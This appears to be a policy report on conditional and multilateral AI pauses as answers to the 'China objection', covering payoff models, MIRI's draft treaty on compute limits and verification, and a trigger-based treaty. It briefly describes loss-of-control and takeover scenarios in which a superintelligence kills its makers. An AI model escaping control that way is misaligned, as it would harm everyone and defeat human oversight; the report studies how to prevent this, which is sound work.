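# Conditional and multilateral AI pauses as answers to the China objection

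## What the China objection claims and what a conditional pause changes

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to building more capable artificial intelligence. Its advocates want time for safety research to catch up with frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general models and the work of building them. The most common reply in the United States, known as the China objection, is that if American developers stop, Chinese developers will carry on and overtake them. A conditional pause is designed to address this objection by binding a country only if its rivals also halt, or only once an agreed warning sign appears. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such proposals, and each needs to be assessed on whether it answers the objection or only shifts the difficulty elsewhere, mainly to enforcement.

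### The objection

On 15 September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters that there could be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Officials also use this argument against measures much milder than a moratorium. President Trump explained the postponement of an order on voluntary government review of new models by saying he wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead over China (Ferguson, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026).

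People think a lead matters this much because of what they expect AI to become. Some expect superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Others speak of artificial general intelligence, a looser term for AI that matches people across most mental work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the Biden administration's China policy to the belief that whichever country built such AI first would gain irreversible dominance.

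The strongest form of the China objection is that AI may soon decide who holds military and economic power, and the American lead is only a matter of months. An American halt would use up that lead and add little safety, because Chinese laboratories would still build the dangerous systems. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and himself wants slower development, makes this last point in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He argues that Chinese projects would run the risks that American firms try to prevent and, if they avoided disaster, could "militarily dominate democracies". So even someone who fears AI more than China has a reason to reject a halt by the United States alone.

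This report divides that argument into four claims, which Johnson and Bessent don't separate. Each can be true or false on its own.

1. A halt by the United States alone would lose its lead.
2. China would refuse to join a halt.
3. China would join and cheat.
4. The United States would find the cheating, or answer it, too late.

An opponent of a pause does not need all of these claims. If China refuses to join, it has no agreement to cheat on. If it joins and cheats, the harm lasts only if the other side is slow to respond. Breakout is the usual term for resuming banned development, secretly or openly, to gain a lead while others still comply. A country's response window is the time it has to act on a rival's breakout before the gain becomes decisive.

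Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that there is a single "lead" to lose. A country can have the best model and still trail in robotics, energy or manufacturing. He thinks the lead that matters is a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other. This seems right, and it means that the claim about losing the lead combines two claims. The first is that China would pass the United States in model capability, which is fairly easy to measure, and the second is that this would give China power over the United States, which is hard to measure.

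### How far behind China is

The American lead rests largely on compute, the chips, data centers and electricity that developers need to train and run AI. In a May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage at about tenfold. The US government protects this lead with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, mainly to China. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to those chips and tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in that conclusion, though few dispute the importance of chips.

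Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model in March 2023. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used a fifth as much to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145 on Epoch's capabilities index, while the original GPT-4 scores 126. Training methods had improved in the meantime. A FLOP count is therefore a good measure of a run's size but only a rough measure of the resulting model's capability, which is a problem for any treaty that sets its limit in FLOP.

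Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI vary with the measure used. On Epoch's index, with data to the end of 2025, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

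Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and America's lead briefly seemed to be over. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding comparisons. A week after the release, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20.

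Some of the disagreement comes from tests whose questions developers can see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, looked at models with downloadable weights, which include most of the leading Chinese ones. They trailed the best closed models by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones. The choice of unit also matters, because two models can be a few percent apart in score and several months apart in time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Epoch AI found that open-weight models in 2026 were on average four months behind, which came to only 8 points on an index where GPT-5 stands at 150.

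The latest estimates do not settle how far Chinese models trail American ones. *Red Lines* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gave a range of three to twelve months; the Chinese site Huxiu carried it in translation. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months and listed export controls among the causes. Four to nine months is a fair estimate for late 2026, though outsiders can compare only the models they can test.

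This differs from how long a halted United States would stay ahead. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen were complaining about theft, but their conclusion also implies that an American halt would slow China, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds this effect into an economic model and finds that a paused leader keeps its place for longer than its raw lead suggests, though not indefinitely. The claim that the United States would lose its lead is therefore doubtful for a halt of a few months, but it looks sound for a halt of several years.

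### Two countries, each choosing to halt or race

A small example makes it easier to see what the rest of the objection depends on. The numbers are illustrative.

Two countries each choose to halt or to race. A country alone in front gains 8 points, and the other loses 8. Racing also risks a catastrophe in which each country would lose 100 points, whichever one caused it, so each percentage point of risk lowers each country's expected score by one point. If both halt, neither gains or loses anything.

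Suppose both governments put the risk at 2 percent if one country races and 3 percent if both do. A country that races alone gets 8 − 2 = 6, and the country that halts gets −8 − 2 = −10. If both race, each gets −3, since neither ends up ahead. Now suppose the governments put the risks at 10 and 15 percent, with everything else unchanged.

| United States | China | Payoffs at 2% and 3% risk (US, China) | Payoffs at 10% and 15% risk (US, China) |
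|---|---|---|---|
| halts | halts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| halts | races | −10, 6 | −18, −2 |
| races | halts | 6, −10 | −2, −18 |
| races | races | −3, −3 | −15, −15 |

At the lower risks, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. If China halts, the United States gets 6 by racing and 0 by halting. If China races, the United States gets −3 by racing and −10 by halting. The same holds for China, so both race and get −3, though both would get 0 if both halted.

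At the higher risks, the United States does better to halt if China halts (0 against −2), because a lead is not worth a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. If China races, the United States still does better to race (−15 against −18). Each side now wants to do whatever the other does. Neither wants to cheat, but both may still race because halting while the other races is the worst result for the side that halts.

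If a government thinks the other side will halt with probability *q*, halting has an expected value of −18(1 − *q*) and racing has an expected value of −2*q* − 15(1 − *q*). Halting is better only when *q* is above 0.6. A government that thinks its rival is 50% likely to stop will race, and on these numbers it will be right to, although both would prefer to stop together. So even the friendlier case needs assurance that the other side will halt. The main way to provide it is verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

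The two columns differ only in beliefs about danger. If the risk from two racers is one and a half times the risk from one, racing is best whatever the rival does while the lone racer's risk is below 8 percent. Between 8 and 16 percent, each side prefers to match the other. Above 16 percent, a country should halt even if its rival races, because the danger added by a second racer would be worse than losing the lead. For someone who thinks the risk is that high, the China objection gives no reason to race, and I suspect that much of the disagreement about China is really about this number.

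Gan's much more detailed model has a similar structure. Both countries benefit from mutual restraint, but each still has a reason to advance in secret. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course alone.

A conditional pause removes from the table the row in which the United States halts while China races, provided the United States halts only when China does and sees immediately what China is doing. China then chooses between 0 and −3, so it has a reason to halt even at the lower risks, where racing had looked like the best choice. This depends on immediate detection. Suppose China joins and then breaks out, and let *d* be the chance that the United States finds out and responds in time. Cheating gives China −3 if the response comes in time and 6 if it does not, an average of 6 − 9*d*, which is worse than the 0 from honest halting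 only if *d* is above two thirds. At the higher risks, cheating is never better than halting. The amount of verification a pause needs therefore depends on how dangerous each government privately thinks AI is, which inspectors cannot check.

The example treats the two countries as equals, which makes the prospects of a deal look better than they are. A halt signed now would freeze an American lead. If that lowers China's payoff by 3 points, a joint halt at the lower risks is worth −3 to Beijing, no better than the race. Chinese commentators have noticed the American advantage. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who think the American calls to slow down and the American refusals both aim to contain China. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory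 committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount". These statements are some evidence that China would refuse a pause, although an adviser's speech is not a government's answer to a concrete offer.

### What campaigners for a pause ask for

Campaigners considered early on whether rivals would also pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree. No major laboratory stopped. The letter was addressed to companies and did not specify how governments would bind one another to a pause.

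PauseAI is a campaign group that wants a halt until developers know how to build such systems safely. The October 2024 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) urges individual countries to act right away, above all the United States, because nearly all the leading companies are there. But it adds that "we cannot expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage" through a long pause that others do not share, and concludes: "This is why we need a global Pause." The proposal calls for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. An agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs and new deployments. Inspectors would track chips, visit data centers and chip factories, and monitor energy use, and whistleblowers would have incentives to come forward.

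PauseAI would forbid training models beyond the level of GPT-4 unless the developer could guarantee safety. The limit covers any model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is expected by its makers to exceed GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a fixed compute limit becomes a poor guide to capability over time, since they put GPT-4 itself over the FLOP limit and Kimi K2 Thinking, a much stronger model, under it. In such cases the rule would have to rely on the criterion of expected capabilities, which is the hardest of the three for an inspector to apply before training ends.

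PauseAI's published answers, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, say that a treaty "should be something that China will want to see as well", given enough enforcement and guarantees that others will stop. In the terms of the example, PauseAI assumes that Beijing already believes in the higher risks. That may be true, but a treaty cannot make Beijing believe in them. Astral Codex Ten observes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, so an argument against a unilateral American pause does not apply to their position, though it does apply to PauseAI's call for the United States to start at once.

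Some who make the objection also allow for reciprocity. Johnson ruled out a moratorium and rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but in the same remarks he said he was sure that Trump and Xi Jinping needed to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another".

### Three kinds of design

A *treaty halt* is the most direct form of conditional pause. Governments sign an agreement to stop frontier development that takes effect once the key countries have joined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, has drafted an agreement for a halt led by the United States and China.

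*Mutual compute limits* leave development legal but restrict its main input. The parties agree on a compute cap, an upper limit on the compute each may own or use for training. A low cap amounts to a halt, while a higher one produces pacing, a deliberate slowing of the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Compute limits are attractive because inspectors can count chips and, as PauseAI points out, few companies make them. Their weakness is that better methods get more out of the same chips, as Kimi K2 Thinking illustrates.

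*Halts prepared for later use* suit governments that are not yet persuaded of the danger. These governments first build an off switch, the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI work quickly, and decide later whether to use it. They may also agree on a trigger, the event or measurement that brings the halt into force. Two governments that now accept the lower risk estimates could sign such an agreement, expecting that a serious warning would persuade them both of the higher ones.

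A pause conditional on China also pausing answers the claim about losing the lead, because the United States would never stop alone. A trigger by itself does not ensure this. If Congress required American companies to stop at some warning sign and China had no matching law, the objection would apply in full once the warning came.

A condition doesn't answer the other three claims. However it is worded, it can't make China sign, and if China declines, the United States keeps racing, which Johnson could accept and PauseAI could not. A signature also doesn't stop China from cheating or give the United States time to respond. If China cheats undetected, the claim that the condition had answered applies again, because the United States is then halting alone without knowing it. In the example, this is the −10 outcome that the condition was meant to rule out.

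## The draft treaty for a halt led by the United States and China

A joint halt needs rules exact enough for each side to hold the other to them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written in November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers a full set. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and is modelled mostly on nuclear and chemical arms control. Under Article I, each party promises not to build superintelligence. It also promises not to permit work that comes materially closer to it, since nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. The paper presents its numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

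The United States and China would be the only initial members of the agreement's Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so either could block any proposal. A technical body under the council would keep the registers, propose changes to the limits and coordinate inspections. In an emergency, its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

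In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented an earlier draft in which an international agency did most of the monitoring. The November text leaves more of the checking to American and Chinese intelligence services, because its drafters expect each government to trust only its own analysis.

### Limits on training

Articles II and IV set the limits by the total FLOP in a training run.

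| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Legal only with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is the training that developers give a model after its first, general training. In the draft treaty, it also includes anything done to a model that existed before the agreement. The paper estimates that 50 to 100 models were already over the 10^24 limit in mid-2025, and people had downloaded many of them. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can stop anyone from improving them much.

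These limits are low. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about twenty times the banned amount of compute to train GPT-4, and Moonshot used about four times the banned amount for Kimi K2 Thinking. PauseAI's limit is ten times higher than the draft treaty's. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many developers besides the largest companies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have, since it obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

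MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and afterwards it may be too late. The draft limits training computation instead, because a developer can estimate FLOP before starting. MIRI calls the choice of 10^24 FLOP "a gamble" that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much computation, using the methods and data available when the agreement begins.

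The draft treaty would stop the arrival of more capable general models. People could keep using the models they have, including those far above the limit, and companies could keep selling access to them. Developers could still build specialised systems for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and the technical body could exempt some of these from the 10^24 limit.

### One training run under the rules

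Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a new language model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It has 1,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that the paper uses as its unit of computing capacity. Under the paper's assumptions about efficiency, the training run takes three and a half days.

The run is between the two main limits, so it is legal but needs approval. The Chinese government reports it to the technical body beforehand, with all the code and training data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector then check in person at the data center that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must agree in writing before training starts. Either may refuse or ask for changes, and the draft does not limit the grounds for refusal. During the run, the company may make only small changes that the technical body has approved in advance. It must hand over saved copies of the model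 on request and stop if the technical body sees worrying abilities. Once the model is finished, officials may test it, and the results may lead them to tighten the limits for everyone.

If the company spends the same 3 × 10^23 FLOP on improving an existing model, the run is illegal because it exceeds the limit for post-training. The company might also try to avoid the inspectors by training on 16 H100s, the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. The run would take about seven months and would still be a violation, because the duty to report depends on the FLOP, not the number of chips.

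American and Chinese officials could therefore each stop a mid-sized model made by a company in the other country. Countries have long let arms inspectors count missiles and watch factories, but giving foreign officials a veto over individual commercial products, with access to the code and data behind them, would be a much bigger concession.

### Declaring and gathering the chips

Article V covers every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country must find these clusters, list them and place them in facilities open to monitoring. It must then update the list at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and destroy old ones only under supervision. Large data centers can stay where they are. Smaller clusters move into shared facilities, but their owners keep their property and use it remotely.

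An appendix sets out a schedule, which Scher and colleagues pair with the time each size of cluster would need to reach the limits.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Days to reach 10^22 FLOP | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 | Year 2 |

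The schedule roughly follows the clusters' speed, so that inspectors reach each one at about the time it could first cross the limit. It doesn't quite match the treaty text, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster, while the appendix expects the smallest to take two years. According to the paper, intelligence services can probably find data centers with 10,000 chips, but it is unclear whether they can find those with 1,000, and they would have real difficulty below 100.

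New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes a machine TSMC needs. Under Article VI, inspectors would track chips from the factory to a declared data center, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under Article VII, inspectors would also check how people use the chips, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

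Under Article VI, the United States would also in effect give up its export controls on AI chips to China, since members could normally buy them from one another. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's consent, and the United States would keep a veto over them. Access to chips would give Beijing a real incentive to join. It would also let China narrow the American advantage in compute, and China would keep the chips if the agreement later broke down.

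### Why the draft also restricts research

Limits on chips alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that, as methods improve, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cluster limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after a year, and to less than one after three years, to give the same protection, and inspectors would end up policing home computers. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress by the same estimate.

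Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips, ways of making them, and methods for training across scattered sites, which would help a developer avoid inspectors. Officials would classify each area as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, but nobody could fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal unless it advanced general abilities.

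The restrictions on research are the least finished part of the design. The draft largely leaves officials to decide which research is permitted and which is restricted, and in the United States a ban on publishing would raise First Amendment problems. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but Scher points out that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

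Checking the ban would be even harder. The authors count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, perhaps a few hundred of them essential, so governments could interview these people and track where they work. But Scher told his audience that verifying the ban was "one of our big question marks". The commentary concedes that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

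### How well the terms have aged

Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe their draft treaty's terms would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, but they expect advances in AI to weaken them. They kept both statements in the abstract when they republished the paper under the same title in July 2026. However, the numbers date from 2025 and may be outdated because AI changes quickly.

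MIRI had allowed for a delay of one or two years before the agreement took effect. The effect of that delay depends on the speed of catch-up progress, which reduces the computation needed to match an earlier model. In December 2025, a month after publishing the agreement, MIRI released an analysis arguing that the computation needed might fall 60-fold a year rather than threefold. At the slower rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP now would match one trained with 3 × 10^24 in November 2025, which is still less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. At the faster rate, it would match one trained with 6 × 10^25 then, nearly three times the computation used for GPT-4. If negotiators copied the 2025 limit into a treaty today, they might permit models close to the ones they meant to prevent.

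The design also depends on humans doing most AI research. Its rules are mainly about training new models, because in August 2025 MIRI did not think existing models could advance the field much by themselves. Once models can, inspectors also have to know what people are using them for in data centers that run them legally. According to the commentary, verification might then become impossible. MIRI noted anecdotal evidence in 2025 that AI was speeding up work inside the companies, and that has gone much further since. A version written today would probably need strict rules on running models as well as training them.

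### Why the halt could last decades, and who could end it

The agreement has no end date. Its authors want it to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. They favor a long halt because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. They write that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that world leaders can always end a long halt early. They also want time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

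Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems could shorten the halt by doing alignment research themselves. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust with it. They say less about a drawback of their own plan. Safety researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models, but under the draft most of them would be studying old models for a long time, although the technical body could grant exemptions for safety evaluations. If alignment research needs better models as well as more time, a strict halt would delay the progress in alignment that is supposed to end it.

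Washington and Beijing would decide when that event had come. The council can amend the agreement by consensus, and other countries can recommend changes but have no vote. The authors suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems
- wide agreement that the methods work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
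- a single, cautious development project under global monitoring

None of these conditions is defined by a measurement, so a government that benefited from the halt could always find that one was not yet met, and its veto alone would keep the halt in place.

A country can also withdraw under Article XV. It must give twelve months' notice and use that time to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later works towards superintelligence, the remaining members may take action against it. These terms might restrain a small country, but a superpower that had decided to leave would be unlikely to give up its clusters and equipment first, and the draft provides no way to make it do so short of force.

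### States outside the agreement

A halt by the United States and China alone would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country would catch up in a couple of years, so they want to prevent superintelligence everywhere, including in states that do not sign the treaty.

Members would first restrict supply, normally refusing to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. A country that joined could buy chips and run existing AI under supervision. This would probably be enough to sway most governments, since they could neither make the chips nor buy them outside the treaty. If a state persisted, members could impose trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and appeal to the UN Security Council.

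If those failed, or time was short, Article XII would permit "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centers. A member could act alone on credible evidence, and the council would review the action afterwards. The acting state would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, keep the action proportionate, and seek no territory or change of government. Members that cheat could be targeted under the same rules. Every member would agree in advance not to treat such an action as aggression, so the United States and China would each accept that the other might strike its data centers.

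The draft makes no exception for nuclear-armed states, but its precedents give little guidance on how to enforce it against them. The authors cite attacks on countries without nuclear weapons: the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Their nuclear-armed example is North Korea, where members of the United Nations relied on sanctions, and the authors accept that the sanctions failed.

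A nuclear-armed state that refused to join would also be free to treat a strike as an attack. Its attacker would be risking nuclear retaliation to stop a computer program that might or might not have become dangerous. The paper accepts this comparison, and a footnote describes a single superintelligence outside the agreement as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". A leader who believes that could rationally order the strike, but one who puts the danger at a few percent probably would not, and the refusing state could guess that a strike was unlikely.

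How much this matters depends on which country refuses. Russia or India would depend heavily on foreign chips, so a blockade might delay them for years without any shooting, unless better algorithms made the chips unnecessary. China, however, makes some of its own chips and already has large data centers. If China refuses, the draft also loses one of the two governments that were to run it, and whatever the United States did next would be an ultimatum to a nuclear power without a joint agreement behind it.

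### Whose superintelligence would be worse

The paper acknowledges that its plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Whether giving up that lead is justified depends partly on how much worse a Chinese superintelligence would be than an American one. Amodei's warning about Chinese military dominance reflects one side of this dispute, the view that a one-party state that controlled a superintelligence might never lose power.

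MIRI's main reply is that nobody would control a superintelligence. Its *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, says that if anyone builds one with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". The superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else, so their nationality would not matter. Scher contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over rivals.

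Scher and colleagues also have a reply for people who think control is possible. As things stand, a private company would probably build the American version, and they think this could leave unmatched power with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". An American victory would then be a poor guarantee of democracy, even in America. This is a fair point, but someone can accept it and still think the Chinese outcome would be worse.

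The dispute matters because it changes how much cheating a person should tolerate. Another calculation with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose the United States would win an open race four times out of five. Losing control of a superintelligence does 100 points of harm, whoever built it, and a superintelligence under Chinese control does *L* points. A halt that holds does no harm, and neither does a superintelligence under American control. Let *p* be the chance that the builder loses control.

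The average loss from racing is then 100*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)*L*. With the treaty, the United States loses only if China cheats and succeeds. If the chance of that is *x*, the average loss is *x*[100*p* + (1 − *p*)*L*]. Signing is better as long as *x* is less than [100*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)*L*] / [100*p* + (1 − *p*)*L*].

| Chance of losing control (*p*) | Cost of Chinese control (*L*) | Sign if the chance of successful cheating is below |
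|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | 50 | 23% |
| 10% | 50 | 35% |
| 90% | 50 | 96% |

Someone who thinks it makes no difference whether the United States or China builds superintelligence should sign the treaty however likely cheating is, because the worst result of signing is the danger that the race would bring anyway. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape control in almost any case should accept nearly as high a risk of cheating. People who think control is likely and don't want China to build superintelligence would need cheating to be much less likely before they signed.

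The table weakens the authors' repeated claim that even a 10 percent risk of extinction justifies the halt. By its figures, a person who believes in a 10 percent risk and fears Chinese control should reject the treaty if cheating has a better than one-in-three chance of success. The claim that it hardly matters who builds superintelligence holds only if the risk is much closer to the one MIRI itself expects. The table also favors the treaty by giving no value to an American superintelligence under control. If *p* is 10 percent, *L* is 50 and such a superintelligence would be worth more than about 26 points, racing is better even when cheating is impossible.

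### The draft and the four claims

The authors agree with opponents of a pause that the United States would lose its lead if it halted alone. They estimate that it could stop for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The draft treaty would avoid this, as would any joint halt. It would also give up the lead as a goal, since neither country could build a better general model while the treaty held, and it would let China buy more chips in the meantime. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead, and not merely avoid falling behind, would still object.

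China might refuse the treaty. The draft offers Beijing an equal seat, a veto and access to chips, which is more than any American government has proposed, but these terms appeal mainly to a government that already fears superintelligence. According to the paper, neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 and the political will did not exist, but it will appear once leaders understand the danger. MIRI adds that a lack of will is common "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a near miss or public pressure could change things quickly. In the meantime, the two governments could start with smaller steps, such as tracking chips at home, setting up secure lines between officials and notifying each other of large training runs. These steps are sensible preparation, but the treaty still depends on China's leaders changing their minds, and the proposal does not answer critics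 who say they won't.

If China joined and cheated, the size of the hidden project would matter most. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone would find a secret cluster of 1,000 H100s. In a year, it could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is thirty times the legal limit and more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the chips for such a cluster may already be there, and smuggled chips are the hardest to trace through sales records.

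The procedure for inspecting a suspected site also has a gap. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's request, up to twenty times a year. But the council makes that request by consensus, and China and the United States both sit on the council, so as written either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each government would then have to rely on its own spies and its willingness to use Article XII against the other.

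An open breakout would be easy to see, so the question is how long the other side would have to respond. If China expelled the inspectors from a declared data center with 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, would take just under four months. A site ten times larger would need twelve days. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce anything decisive. The drafters considered having countries dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them, which they think could lengthen a breakout to a decade or more. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI, and are relying on the other side to act within those months.

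## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the problem of agreeing on a trigger

MIRI wrote its draft treaty for governments that already fear superintelligence enough to stop. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with AI's threat to human survival, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that might suit governments that are less worried. They would agree now to halt later if public bodies that test AI found the risk unacceptable.

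### From the 2024 article to the 2025 outline

The Observatory first proposed the treaty in TIME in late 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to "loss of control", meaning that nobody could stop a system from pursuing harmful goals. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would decide when AI was too close. Developers could still build narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery. They could also build more general ones if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year.

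*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned this idea into an outline of a treaty. The treaty would ideally cover company and government models, for civilian or military use. Models above a compute threshold would need an audit, but the paper leaves the number to the institutes. The treaty proposals it reviews set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2 Thinking falls within that range, so whether a model of its size needed an audit would depend on the number the institutes chose.

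Staff from the institutes or other public bodies would test each selected model several times during development. They could examine its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use.

The paper's abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but under the provisions an institute only decides that a model poses an unacceptable risk, and the governments must then make sure that its development stops. The outline doesn't specify what level of risk is unacceptable, how a pause would end, or what can be done if a government ignores its own institute.

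In spring 2025, just after the United States and China had agreed to cut tariffs, the Observatory urged Presidents Trump and Xi in the South China Morning Post to sign such a treaty. It also wanted China to join the international network of safety institutes, which had left China out, and joint control of compute to replace American export controls. An article in The Jakarta Post (2026) made a similar appeal before the two presidents' planned meeting in September 2026, comparing early preparation to insurance.

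### Why a later halt may be easier to sign

The treaty builds on if-then commitments, which are promises that take effect if testers find specified dangerous abilities in a model. For instance, a developer might promise to stop training until safeguards are in place if a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other AI scientists recommended such commitments in *Science* in 2024. Several AI companies have adopted policies of this kind, but each chooses its own thresholds.

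According to the Observatory, a treaty between states would mean that neither country had to restrain itself alone. The two would also not have to agree on when dangerous AI will arrive, because the halt would begin only when such AI was close. A government that expects no danger for a decade could sign alongside one that expects it in two years.

A variant of the two-country example from the start of this report shows how much the second point could matter to Beijing. The payoffs for a race are the same, but China loses 6 points from a joint halt because the halt freezes an American lead, and Beijing sees a one-in-ten chance that the higher risks are the true ones.

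| China's options, if the United States does the same | Low risk (90% likely) | High risk (10% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race throughout | −3 | −15 | −4.2 |
| Halt now | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Halt only if the risk proves high | −3 | −6 | −3.3 |

Beijing would reject an immediate halt but accept a conditional one. The trigger can sometimes miss real danger or raise a false alarm, and on these numbers China still gains as long as the trigger is more than three times as likely to go off when there is real danger as when there is none.

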